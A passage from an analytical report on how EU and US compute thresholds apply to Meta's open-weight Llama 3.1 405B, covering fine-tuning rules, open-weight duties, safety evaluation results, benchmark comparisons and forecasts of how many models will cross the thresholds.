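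Parts of the last row might also fail, because the ban on military work covers every army and the ban on spam covers something most people would call a nuisance. The user limit alone is enough for the licence to fail.

The licence would matter more if Meta persuaded the Commission that the 405B is no longer among the most advanced models. The model would then leave the systemic-risk class, and the licence would be the only obstacle to the exemption. Meta could remove that obstacle by republishing the same weights under a standard open-source licence. The licence is already the only obstacle for the 70B, because its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

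### The one-third rule

People often fine-tune the 405B for their own purposes. The European Commission tells developers who build on existing weights to include the compute that went into those weights, so any fine-tuned copy of the 405B has a total above 10^25 FLOP. If the total alone decided who had duties, anyone who fine-tuned the model even slightly would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

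The Commission avoids this by limiting who counts as a provider. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405B, that is:

3.8×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP

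At 2.43 trillion operations per token, a modifier would reach this level after about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used. Under the 6PD formula the number of parameters cancels out:

6 × P × D_new > (6 × P × D_original) ÷ 3, so D_new > D_original ÷ 3

Someone who modifies a small model therefore gets the same relative allowance as someone who modifies a large one. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one on it.

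Training the 405B on 5.2 trillion more tokens would take about 22 days on 16,384 chips at the speed Meta achieved. A third of Meta's GPU-hours would cost about $20 million at $2 an hour. Strictly, the Commission uses the cumulative total, about 4.0×10^25, for models with systemic risk. This raises the modifier's allowance from 5.2 to 5.5 trillion tokens.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Training the 405B on about 1.4 trillion more tokens would use that much compute. Because Meta published its compute figure, modifiers can use nearly four times as much before reaching their limit.

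Meta's work on the 405B shows that ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the limit. The first row of the table is an invented example of a law firm that fine-tunes the model with three passes over 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each.

| Further training of the 405B | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm's fine-tuning | 7×10^20 | 0.006% |
| Meta's post-training, as estimated above | 5×10^23 | 4% |
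| Meta's long-text stage, 800 billion tokens | 1.9×10^24 | 15% |
| Ten times Meta's estimated post-training | 5×10^24 | 39% |
| The one-third limit | 1.3×10^25 | 100% |

The law firm would need about 500 chip-hours, or $1,000 at the same price. Even a company that repeated everything Meta did after the main run would use about a fifth of its allowance. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", because developers are using more compute to modify models.

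The smaller 70B model could cross the EU threshold if another company trained it further. Meta used about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train it, so training it on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring the total to 10^25. The additional training would also use more than a third of the original compute, so the company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though Meta's original 70B was below the threshold.

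The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to the risk from removing its safeguards. Someone could produce a version of the 405B that never refuses dangerous requests by training on far fewer than 5 trillion tokens, or could start from the pre-trained version. The change could still significantly affect systemic risk, which is one of the Commission's criteria.

The one-third test is only an indicator, so the European Commission could in principle still treat a developer who falls below the threshold as a provider. This seems unlikely, because the Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

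The guidelines also don't explain whether a company that modifies an already modified model should count the earlier company's compute. If one company adds a quarter of the 405B's training compute and a second adds another quarter to the result, together they have added half, but neither has passed a third on its own.

### Who answers for a modified copy

When someone makes a small change to the 405B, Meta remains the model's provider, and the modifier takes on none of the duties for general-purpose models. A modifier who builds the model into a product, such as a chatbot for patients, may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. But nobody has to report to the AI Office on the modified model itself.

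The Commission makes the modifier responsible once a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, because it thinks the original provider cannot foresee the effects of so large a change. This implies that Meta should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards, and cover them in its own risk assessment. Under the licence, users own their modified versions, assume the risks of using the model and must indemnify Meta against claims by others. These terms apply only between Meta and its users, so they can't transfer Meta's duties under the Act.

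A company that passed the one-third limit would have to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. It would have to document only its own changes and new training data. It would probably also have to comply sooner than Meta, because a heavily modified version released in late 2026 would be a new model on the market, with no transition period.

Meta licensed the 405B to European users. If it had clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, it could have avoided being the model's provider in Europe, and a company that then built the model into a product for Europeans would have been the provider instead.

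### Duties that depend on control of the weights

Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, but the AI Office is likely to compare the company's measures with it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers published weights in several parts of its safety and security chapter but has no separate regime for open models. Some measures stop applying once the weights are public, and others become much harder to carry out.

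Signatories to the Code protect a model against theft until they publish or securely delete its weights, so the duty for the released 405B would have ended on 23 July 2024. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would have no reason to steal it. Publishing a strong model can therefore exempt weaker ones, including those of other companies. If the Code had existed in 2024, the 405B would have exempted most models at the time, but stronger open models have since raised the exemption threshold.

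If a model's risks become unacceptable, signatories restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it as necessary. Meta could remove the 405B from its own site and ask the repositories and cloud companies that host it to do the same. This would have some effect because many users rent access to the model, but every downloaded copy would still work.

The licence would do little to help Meta recall the model. Users have to delete it only if Meta terminates their licence, which it can do only if they breach its terms. Those who comply can keep the 405B and continue to give it to others. Meta might be able to restrict some uses by changing its acceptable-use policy, which the licence incorporates, but it is doubtful that a later change would bind people who had already accepted the licence, and Meta would also have to find them.

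Samwald and colleagues list ways to monitor a model's use without the provider's server logs, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, collecting user feedback, and rewarding people who report flaws. Meta could use all of these for the 405B. Its acceptable-use policy already gives an address for reporting violations, though Meta would have to rely on reports from people other than the violators.

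Open developers have an advantage in one part of monitoring. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights counts as giving access. Any researcher with enough hardware can test the 405B, including its pre-trained version, without Meta's permission.

It is unclear when the monitoring should stop. Under the Code, it lasts until the provider retires the model from the market, but other people can keep distributing the 405B after Meta stops.

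The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so Meta would not be late merely because it heard about an incident months later.

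Signatories to the Code are expected to follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream modifiers how to report incidents. They also have to analyse the cause of an incident, including the inputs that produced the harmful output. Meta might never see those inputs if a criminal ran the 405B on their own machine. Signatories need only provide the information they have, and they can record that the rest is missing.

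Most of the Code's influence on an open model therefore comes before release. Signatories choose safeguards with their plans for distribution in mind, and the safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. When deciding whether the risks are acceptable, signatories must leave a safety margin in case safeguards fail. One safeguard that Samwald and colleagues give as an example is to withhold the weights at first, so that a developer can offer the model through its own servers and see how people use it before deciding on a release that can't be reversed. Meta released the 405B's weights a year before the Code existed.

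The 405B's age could also make compliance easier for newer models. Under the Code, a signatory can use a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 as a "safe reference model" if the signatory knows it well enough and has no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The signatory can then skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a new model that scores no higher and shows no new risks. Meta would know the 405B well enough to use it this way if it signed the Code. Other companies have the weights but not the training data, so their case would be weaker.

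### The US government's report on open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July, a week after the 405B's release. The report covers open-weight models that meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's order.

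The NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose monitoring and recommended against restrictions "at this time". In its fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) limited this advice to currently available systems and cited the benefit that small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals can build on open models.

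According to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond the risks of AI in general. Publishing the weights adds little danger if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a private model. It adds more if the private model would refuse and its owner would close the criminal's account.

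The NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the evidence justified it. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists standards, audits and disclosures among the ways to collect evidence, and says the last two could be compulsory if appropriate. The NTIA left open the option of restricting access to models later.

This approach depends on the government noticing a dangerous model in time, and the NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Monitoring also works less well for open models than for most products. If officials find that a published model is dangerous, they can restrict the next one, but people already have copies of the first. Waiting for evidence therefore makes most sense if danger grows gradually from one model to the next, so that evidence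 from a harmless model gives warning of a harmful one.

The NTIA's report recommended policies and imposed no duties on Meta. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, five months before the 405B came out, so the comments could not have drawn on experience with it.

### The same threshold for open and closed models

The EU applies the 10^25 threshold and the Article 55 duties to open and closed models alike. Critics of open release could argue that this is too lenient. If a company discovers six months after release that its private model helps people make weapons, it can quickly change the model. Meta can't change copies of the 405B that people have already downloaded, so it can't fix problems in them that its tests missed. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. At the same level of capability, a model with public weights could therefore cause more harm, which might justify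 a lower threshold for open models.

The first argument for lighter treatment is that outsiders can scrutinize the model. Researchers can study the 405B's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments on the same version, and publish results Meta doesn't like. With a private model, the owner decides who can examine it and may change it between tests. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), a statement from a group that campaigns for open technology, also cites benefits for competition, innovation and public safety.

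The competition argument is strong for small companies, which can run the 405B themselves or choose between hosts, so they don't depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or withdraw the model. It is weaker for Meta's largest rivals because of the 700-million-user clause. Supporters of openness can also object that duties such as monitoring and recall cost an open developer money while providing little protection.

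The two sides disagree mostly about marginal risk. The 405B's marginal risk has probably fallen since 2024, because criminals can now download stronger models. But its capabilities haven't declined, so if it could have given someone decisive help with a biological weapon in 2024, it still could in 2030. The fall in marginal risk is reassuring only if the 405B was not that dangerous to begin with, which has to be judged by testing the model itself.

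The threshold mainly serves to select models for closer examination, and there is good reason to examine open and closed models at the same level of compute, but the examination itself should differ. Before release, a developer that plans to publish the weights should finish testing the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. The Code comes close to this by requiring evaluators to match the skills of likely misusers, including through fine-tuning. For open models, a regulator would gain more from stricter tests before release than from demanding monitoring and recall plans that the developer can't carry out.

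## Does training compute track capability and risk?

A training compute threshold for closer examination works only if the models above it are the ones that need examining. The 405B is a good test case because Meta published its training compute, benchmark scores and some safety test results, and other developers have since matched the model with far less compute.

### The 405B against the best models of July 2024

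The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models. That was about right for the 405B in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares it with leading private models on 16 benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard even for people with a search engine.

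| Benchmark (score in %) | 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

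On the 16 benchmarks, the 405B beat GPT-4 on 14 and GPT-4o on nine. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 15 for which Meta reports Claude's score, though Claude was well ahead on GPQA. Several of these gaps are smaller than a point, and Meta chose the benchmarks. But Epoch AI's independent index also suggests that the 405B was competitive with the leading models, ranking it second among the models of the time.

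Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on similar amounts of text with similar methods, so the models also show the effect of compute when little else changes. By the Commission's formula, training took about 7×10^23 FLOP for the 8B, 6.3×10^24 for the 70B and 3.8×10^25 for the 405B. Their GPQA scores were 32.8, 46.7 and 51.1. Going from the 8B to the 70B took about nine times the compute and added 14 points, while going from the 70B to the 405B took six times the compute and added four. The 405B beat the 70B on every benchmark in the table, though often narrowly.

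Between developers, training compute tracks capability much less closely. NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B, released a month before the 405B, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta's 70B used about a third of that compute and beat it on nine of the ten benchmarks Meta reports for both, including MATH, where it scored 68.0 to Nemotron's 41.1. Two of the ten comparisons used different prompting methods. If the Act had applied that summer, it would have put NVIDIA's model in the systemic-risk class but not Meta's higher-scoring 70B.

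### Did the model help attackers?

A model can be among the most capable and still not be dangerous. Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran its own tests of whether the model gave dangerous help, but the company had an obvious interest in the results.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the main study of cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 employees, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each had an hour to attack a simulated network using only the internet, then an hour to attack a different target of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person finished, from scouting the network to gaining full control of a machine.

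Novices completed 22% more phases with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase in either hour.

That is decent evidence against dramatic help, but it is weak evidence against modest help for beginners. When 31 people each take both tests, the smallest effect that a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

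(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √31 ≈ 0.50 standard deviations

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Half a standard deviation is a fairly large effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they could detect only large ones. Every volunteer used the model second, so practice may have made it look more useful than it was. It may also have looked less useful than it was because some volunteers' sessions ran into their next meeting and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers.

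Meta also tested whether its models could carry out a cyberattack on their own. Llama 3 70B and 405B had to work through the stages of a ransomware attack on a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. They found open ports and running services but never broke in. The Llama Team reports 20 runs for the 70B and 23 for the 405B, while Wan and colleagues report 85 runs, which may include other models. Wan and colleagues did not try step-by-step reasoning prompts, fine-tuning or software that helps a model plan, and they say skilled attackers might get better results with these. This matters more for the 405B than for a model with private weights, because anyone with the 405B's weights and the hardware to run it can spend months trying.

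Training compute was a poor predictor of performance in other tests that compared the 405B with smaller models. In a simulation of spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), the 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B in 14%. Llama 3 70B played the victim and judged the results, so the success rates may not hold for real people. The judge also rated Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than the 405B, although Qwen was trained with only about 3×10^24 FLOP.

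In other tests, the largest Llama came out riskier. It complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to run code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B, and it reproduced short English passages from its training data word for word almost twice as often. It was also the best of the tested models at exploiting flaws in programs, more than 20% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, but these were toy programs of a few dozen lines.

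### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had some. All the teams could use the internet, and one group also had a Llama 3 model with web search, code tools and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on four stages, from obtaining the agent to delivering it, for accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding.

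The Llama Team reported that the model made no significant difference, either across all the teams or in separate analyses of the 70B, the 405B, chemical scenarios and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to chemical and biological threats.

The design is sensible, and giving the teams search tools and papers made the test more demanding than questioning the model on its own. But Meta doesn't say how many teams took part or what they scored. It says it checked beforehand that the study was large enough, but without the numbers nobody else can tell how much help from the model the study could have missed. It also doesn't say whether the teams used a version that would refuse dangerous requests. If they did, the result is weak evidence about what people can do after removing the refusals. Meta did use a version without safety training for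 its phishing tests.

Outside reviewers mostly reached similar conclusions about models of that generation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that public language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. It added that information alone is not enough, because an attacker still has to make, test and release the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a range of models had not significantly improved on plans made with the internet alone, but it also reported that some newer models produced better plans than people with a relevant PhD.

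Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged Meta's finding most directly in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, reporting that Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Most safety studies assume that such work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through laboratory practice. Brent and McKelvey think much of this knowledge can be put into words, so a chatbot can convey it.

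These findings are compatible because a model can give accurate instructions without improving on what the same person would find online, and Meta measured only the improvement. Meta's teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so its study can't settle whether good instructions are enough to carry out a plan. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Chinese study of models with 7 to 405 billion parameters, found that none crossed its highest danger level, but it could not rule out that most had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risk.

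### Smaller training runs that caught up

Meta released the first clear counter-example to the EU threshold, Llama 3.3 70B, in December 2024, less than five months after the 405B. Its pre-training run used about 6×10^24 FLOP, and Meta credited the improvement to better post-training.

| Benchmark (score in %) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
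| MATH | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |

The new 70B did better at mathematics and following instructions than a model trained with six times as much compute. It did worse on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on how many facts a model has learned, so size still made some difference.

Later the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion work on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives:

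6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the 405B's. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 scored 59.1 on GPQA against 51.1 for the 405B, and 75.9 against 73.3 on MMLU-Pro. It solved 42.0% of a set of real software bugs, against 24.5% for the 405B. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters for every token would give 6×10^25 FLOP, more than the 405B's compute, but V3 uses only a small share of them for each token.

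The gap has widened since. The table uses the developers' own GPQA scores and compute calculated from the parameter and token counts they published. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gave 2.1 million chip-hours instead, so the table shows the maximum compute those chips could have done in that time.

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the 405B's | GPQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 100% | 49 to 51 |
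| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.3×10^24 | 17% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 9% | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0×10^24 | 8% | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | at most 7.5×10^24 | under 20% | 80.1 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 6.8×10^24 | 18% | 86.0 |

Developers report these scores themselves, and GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so some may have leaked into training data. The compute figures for Kimi K2 and GLM-5 also leave out post-training. GLM-5's total would exceed the EU threshold if post-training used nearly half as much compute as pre-training. Still, all of these models have published weights and match or beat the 405B on this test with a pre-training run below 10^25 FLOP.

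Whether this counts against the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced of their time. By December 2024, matching the 405B was no longer enough, since OpenAI had already reported about 78% on GPQA for its o1 model, so leaving out Llama 3.3 was consistent with the Act's definition. But if the worry is that a model above some fixed level of ability can help someone make a weapon, then two equally capable models deserve equal attention, and the EU threshold covers only the one that took more compute to train.

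### Distillation under the EU count

Small models often improve by learning from large ones. The EU's count of a small model's training compute includes the compute used to generate private data for it with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model.

For a 70B model, that data adds too little to matter. The model could use another 3.7×10^24 FLOP before reaching the EU threshold, and the 405B uses 8.1×10^11 FLOP to write a token. The number of tokens that would bring the 70B up to the threshold is therefore:

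3.7×10^24 ÷ 8.1×10^11 ≈ 4.6 trillion

At the average length of the answers in Meta's fine-tuning data, about 310 tokens, that is about 15 billion answers. The 70B model would also have to train on them, which takes another 4.2×10^11 FLOP per token. With that compute included, the model would reach the threshold after about 3 trillion tokens if it trained on each token once. Meta's model card mentions 25 million synthetic examples, so ordinary distillation would use far fewer tokens than this.

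A more efficient parent model lowers the compute count further. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so it can generate the same text with an eleventh of the 405B's compute. The 70B would then reach the threshold after about 7.5 trillion generated tokens, and most of the added compute would come from training on those tokens rather than generating them.

DeepSeek has shown that a small amount of such data can improve a model substantially. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering, and used it to write most of about 800,000 training examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them, which raised its GPQA score from 50.5 to 65.2, well above the 405B's. If the examples averaged a generous 10,000 tokens, writing them took about 6×10^20 FLOP and one pass of training on them took about 3.4×10^21. Together that is less than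 a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the 70B.

The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, considers a developer that distils a large model to stay below 10^25 FLOP. It doubts this would work reliably, because the Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its measured capabilities. The Act does allow this, but the Commission would first have to notice the model and test it, whereas the compute threshold applies without either step.

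Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose. That rule applies to the much lower 10^23 threshold, which any 70B model exceeds with its own training compute. If the same rule applied at 10^25, every model that Meta distilled from the 405B would count as a systemic-risk model, even the 8B.

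### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

R1's own ability came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. V3's main training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek later said the extra work that produced R1 took about 147,000, or 5% more. That work raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 39.2% to 79.8%, and the GPQA score from 59.1% to 71.5%. By the EU's count, V3 and R1 used nearly the same amount of compute, about a third of the threshold.

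Scaling laws cover pre-training but not the gains from reinforcement learning, so adding the two kinds of compute gives a total with no established relationship to capability. Heim and Koessler made this point in 2024 and recommended counting only pre-training. They expected the rest to be negligible, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute and at most 14% in any large model they knew of. But xAI's chart at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using as much compute as pre-training. Counting only pre-training would miss half of such a model's compute, while the EU's cumulative count would include it but weight every operation equally.

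The 405B predates this change. Meta considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale, so it chose simpler post-training methods, and post-training in total probably used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Training compute is therefore a better measure of the 405B than of most leading models of 2026.

Users can also improve a model's answers by using more compute at inference. They can have it reason for longer, generate many answers and keep the best, or use a search engine and other tools in a loop. A 1,000-token answer from the 405B takes about 8×10^14 FLOP. Generating a thousand to choose from takes about 8×10^17 FLOP, or about one part in 47 million of the compute used to pre-train the model.

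Neither threshold counts any of this, because it happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at the time of use could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. Adding this compute to the count would not work well, because the total would depend on what each user did with the model. However, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute per question probably couldn't make good use of most of it.

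According to Heim and Koessler, improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even a fivefold gain would give the 405B the equivalent of 1.9×10^26 FLOP, above the US trigger, and the 70B about 3×10^25, above the EU one. Such gains could come from giving the models tools and letting them work in repeated steps. The 405B's results on vulnerable programs in Meta's cyber tests came from single attempts without tools, and Wan and colleagues cite work at Google in which tools and repeated steps improved other models' results.

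### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

In July 2024, the month Meta released the 405B, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied in the August revision of their paper that she had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds.

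Hooker mainly argues that the link between compute and capability keeps changing, because better data, better post-training and new designs let small models overtake large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 405B's history also supports her argument, since a 70B model caught up with it within five months.

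Heim and Koessler accept that this happens but describe it as gradual progress that regulators can follow, not as a way around the rules. The three Llama 3.1 models and the 405B's rank at its release support their point that a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* goes further and claims that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The 405B's release can't be used to confirm that, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much compute they used to train GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

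Hooker also objects that no government has explained why risk should change at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Meta's results give no reason to think anything special happens at 10^25, since neither the 70B model below that threshold nor the 405B model above it gave significant help in its weapons study. But one model can't show whether a dangerous ability might appear suddenly in a larger one, and the drafters of the 2023 US order were most worried about models larger than any that then existed.

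Heim and Koessler want compute only to pick out models for a closer look, and tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. They don't claim that danger starts at a particular number. Other areas of law use thresholds this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess their risks without treating each of them as harmful.

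The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Two of Hooker's more technical objections matter less for this model. She complained that the rules defined FLOP so loosely that developers could manipulate the count. The Commission has since defined it in some detail, and every reasonable estimate for the 405B falls between the two thresholds anyway. She also objected that a FLOP count treats a model with safety training the same as one without. For a model with open weights, that is an advantage of measuring compute, because anyone can remove the safety training.

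A compute threshold is a crude filter, and how much its errors matter depends on which rules it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules about process, such as registering a model with the government, from rules that restrict what a developer may release. Registering a harmless model is only unnecessary paperwork, but banning one because of its training compute would do real damage, and the paper calls for careful analysis of costs and benefits before any such ban. Heim and Koessler agree that a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties, and they would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

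The US order was close to this approach, because it mainly required companies to report information. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk are heavier. For the 405B, they include testing and incident reporting for as long as the model is in use. A reassuring result in a study like Meta's would probably reduce the safeguards Meta needs without ending these duties. That burden seems tolerable for a company of Meta's size. The harm from leaving a model uncovered is harder to judge, because it depends on whether models like Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 are dangerous, and a compute threshold gives no one a reason to check.

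Hooker's point about government capacity may be the most serious one for defenders of the filter, since they assume that the models it catches will then be properly evaluated. The EU threshold did catch the 405B, one of the best models of its day. But Meta does not have to evaluate it until August 2027, three years after releasing the weights for download.

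## Keeping a fixed threshold current

When Meta released the 405B, few models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A few months earlier, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) had described that level as the frontier of training compute in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, and warned that compute thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models.

A fixed threshold catches more models each year because training a model above it gets cheaper and more companies can afford to do so. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of models above lower compute levels grew in the same way earlier. The table shows how many notable models in Epoch AI's database had passed each level by the end of each year, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

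| Training compute above | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

### Counts so far

Epoch had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Its list now has 33 but stops in mid-2025, so the figures for 2026 are forecasts.

Far fewer models have passed 10^26. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6×10^26. The only other model on the list estimated above 10^26 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. Epoch's preliminary estimate for it is 5.2×10^25, or 1.4 times the 405B's compute, whereas Zuckerberg had predicted a nearly tenfold increase.

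Summaries of these data can seem to contradict each other. The reference site Longterm Wiki counts 12 organisations, while others count more than 30 models. Epoch's list has 33 models from 12 developers, and OpenAI and Google have the most entries. Epoch counts the 405B once, however many fine-tuned versions exist.

Epoch's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. It includes eight models that have no compute estimate, based on their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch thinks another 22 models are below 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out that they are above it.

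For many private models, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it left the Llama 3 family out of the data, it estimated 4.6×10^25 for the 405B, which is fairly close to the real figure. Its estimate for the 70B was 2.0×10^25, which is three times the real figure and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

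Not every model above 10^25 has duties under the AI Act. Some are not on the EU market, and it is unclear whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora count as general-purpose models. All 33 date from before August 2025, so any that were on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as the 405B does.

### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast the world's supply of AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes to estimate how many will pass each threshold.

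1. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the trend in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with the forecast counting three times as much.
2. They allotted 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
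3. They gave the largest model of each year between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among size bands using the pattern of past years, in which models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute as a group. About 90% therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They then filled each band with randomly sized models until its compute ran out, repeated this 1,000 times and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median and the range that contained 90% of the results. The counts are cumulative.

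| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The forecast has been close so far. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch had found 24. In mid-2025 Epoch's list had 33, already above the bottom of the forecast's range for the end of that year. Nine more models in the second half would have brought it to 42, close to the median of 45.

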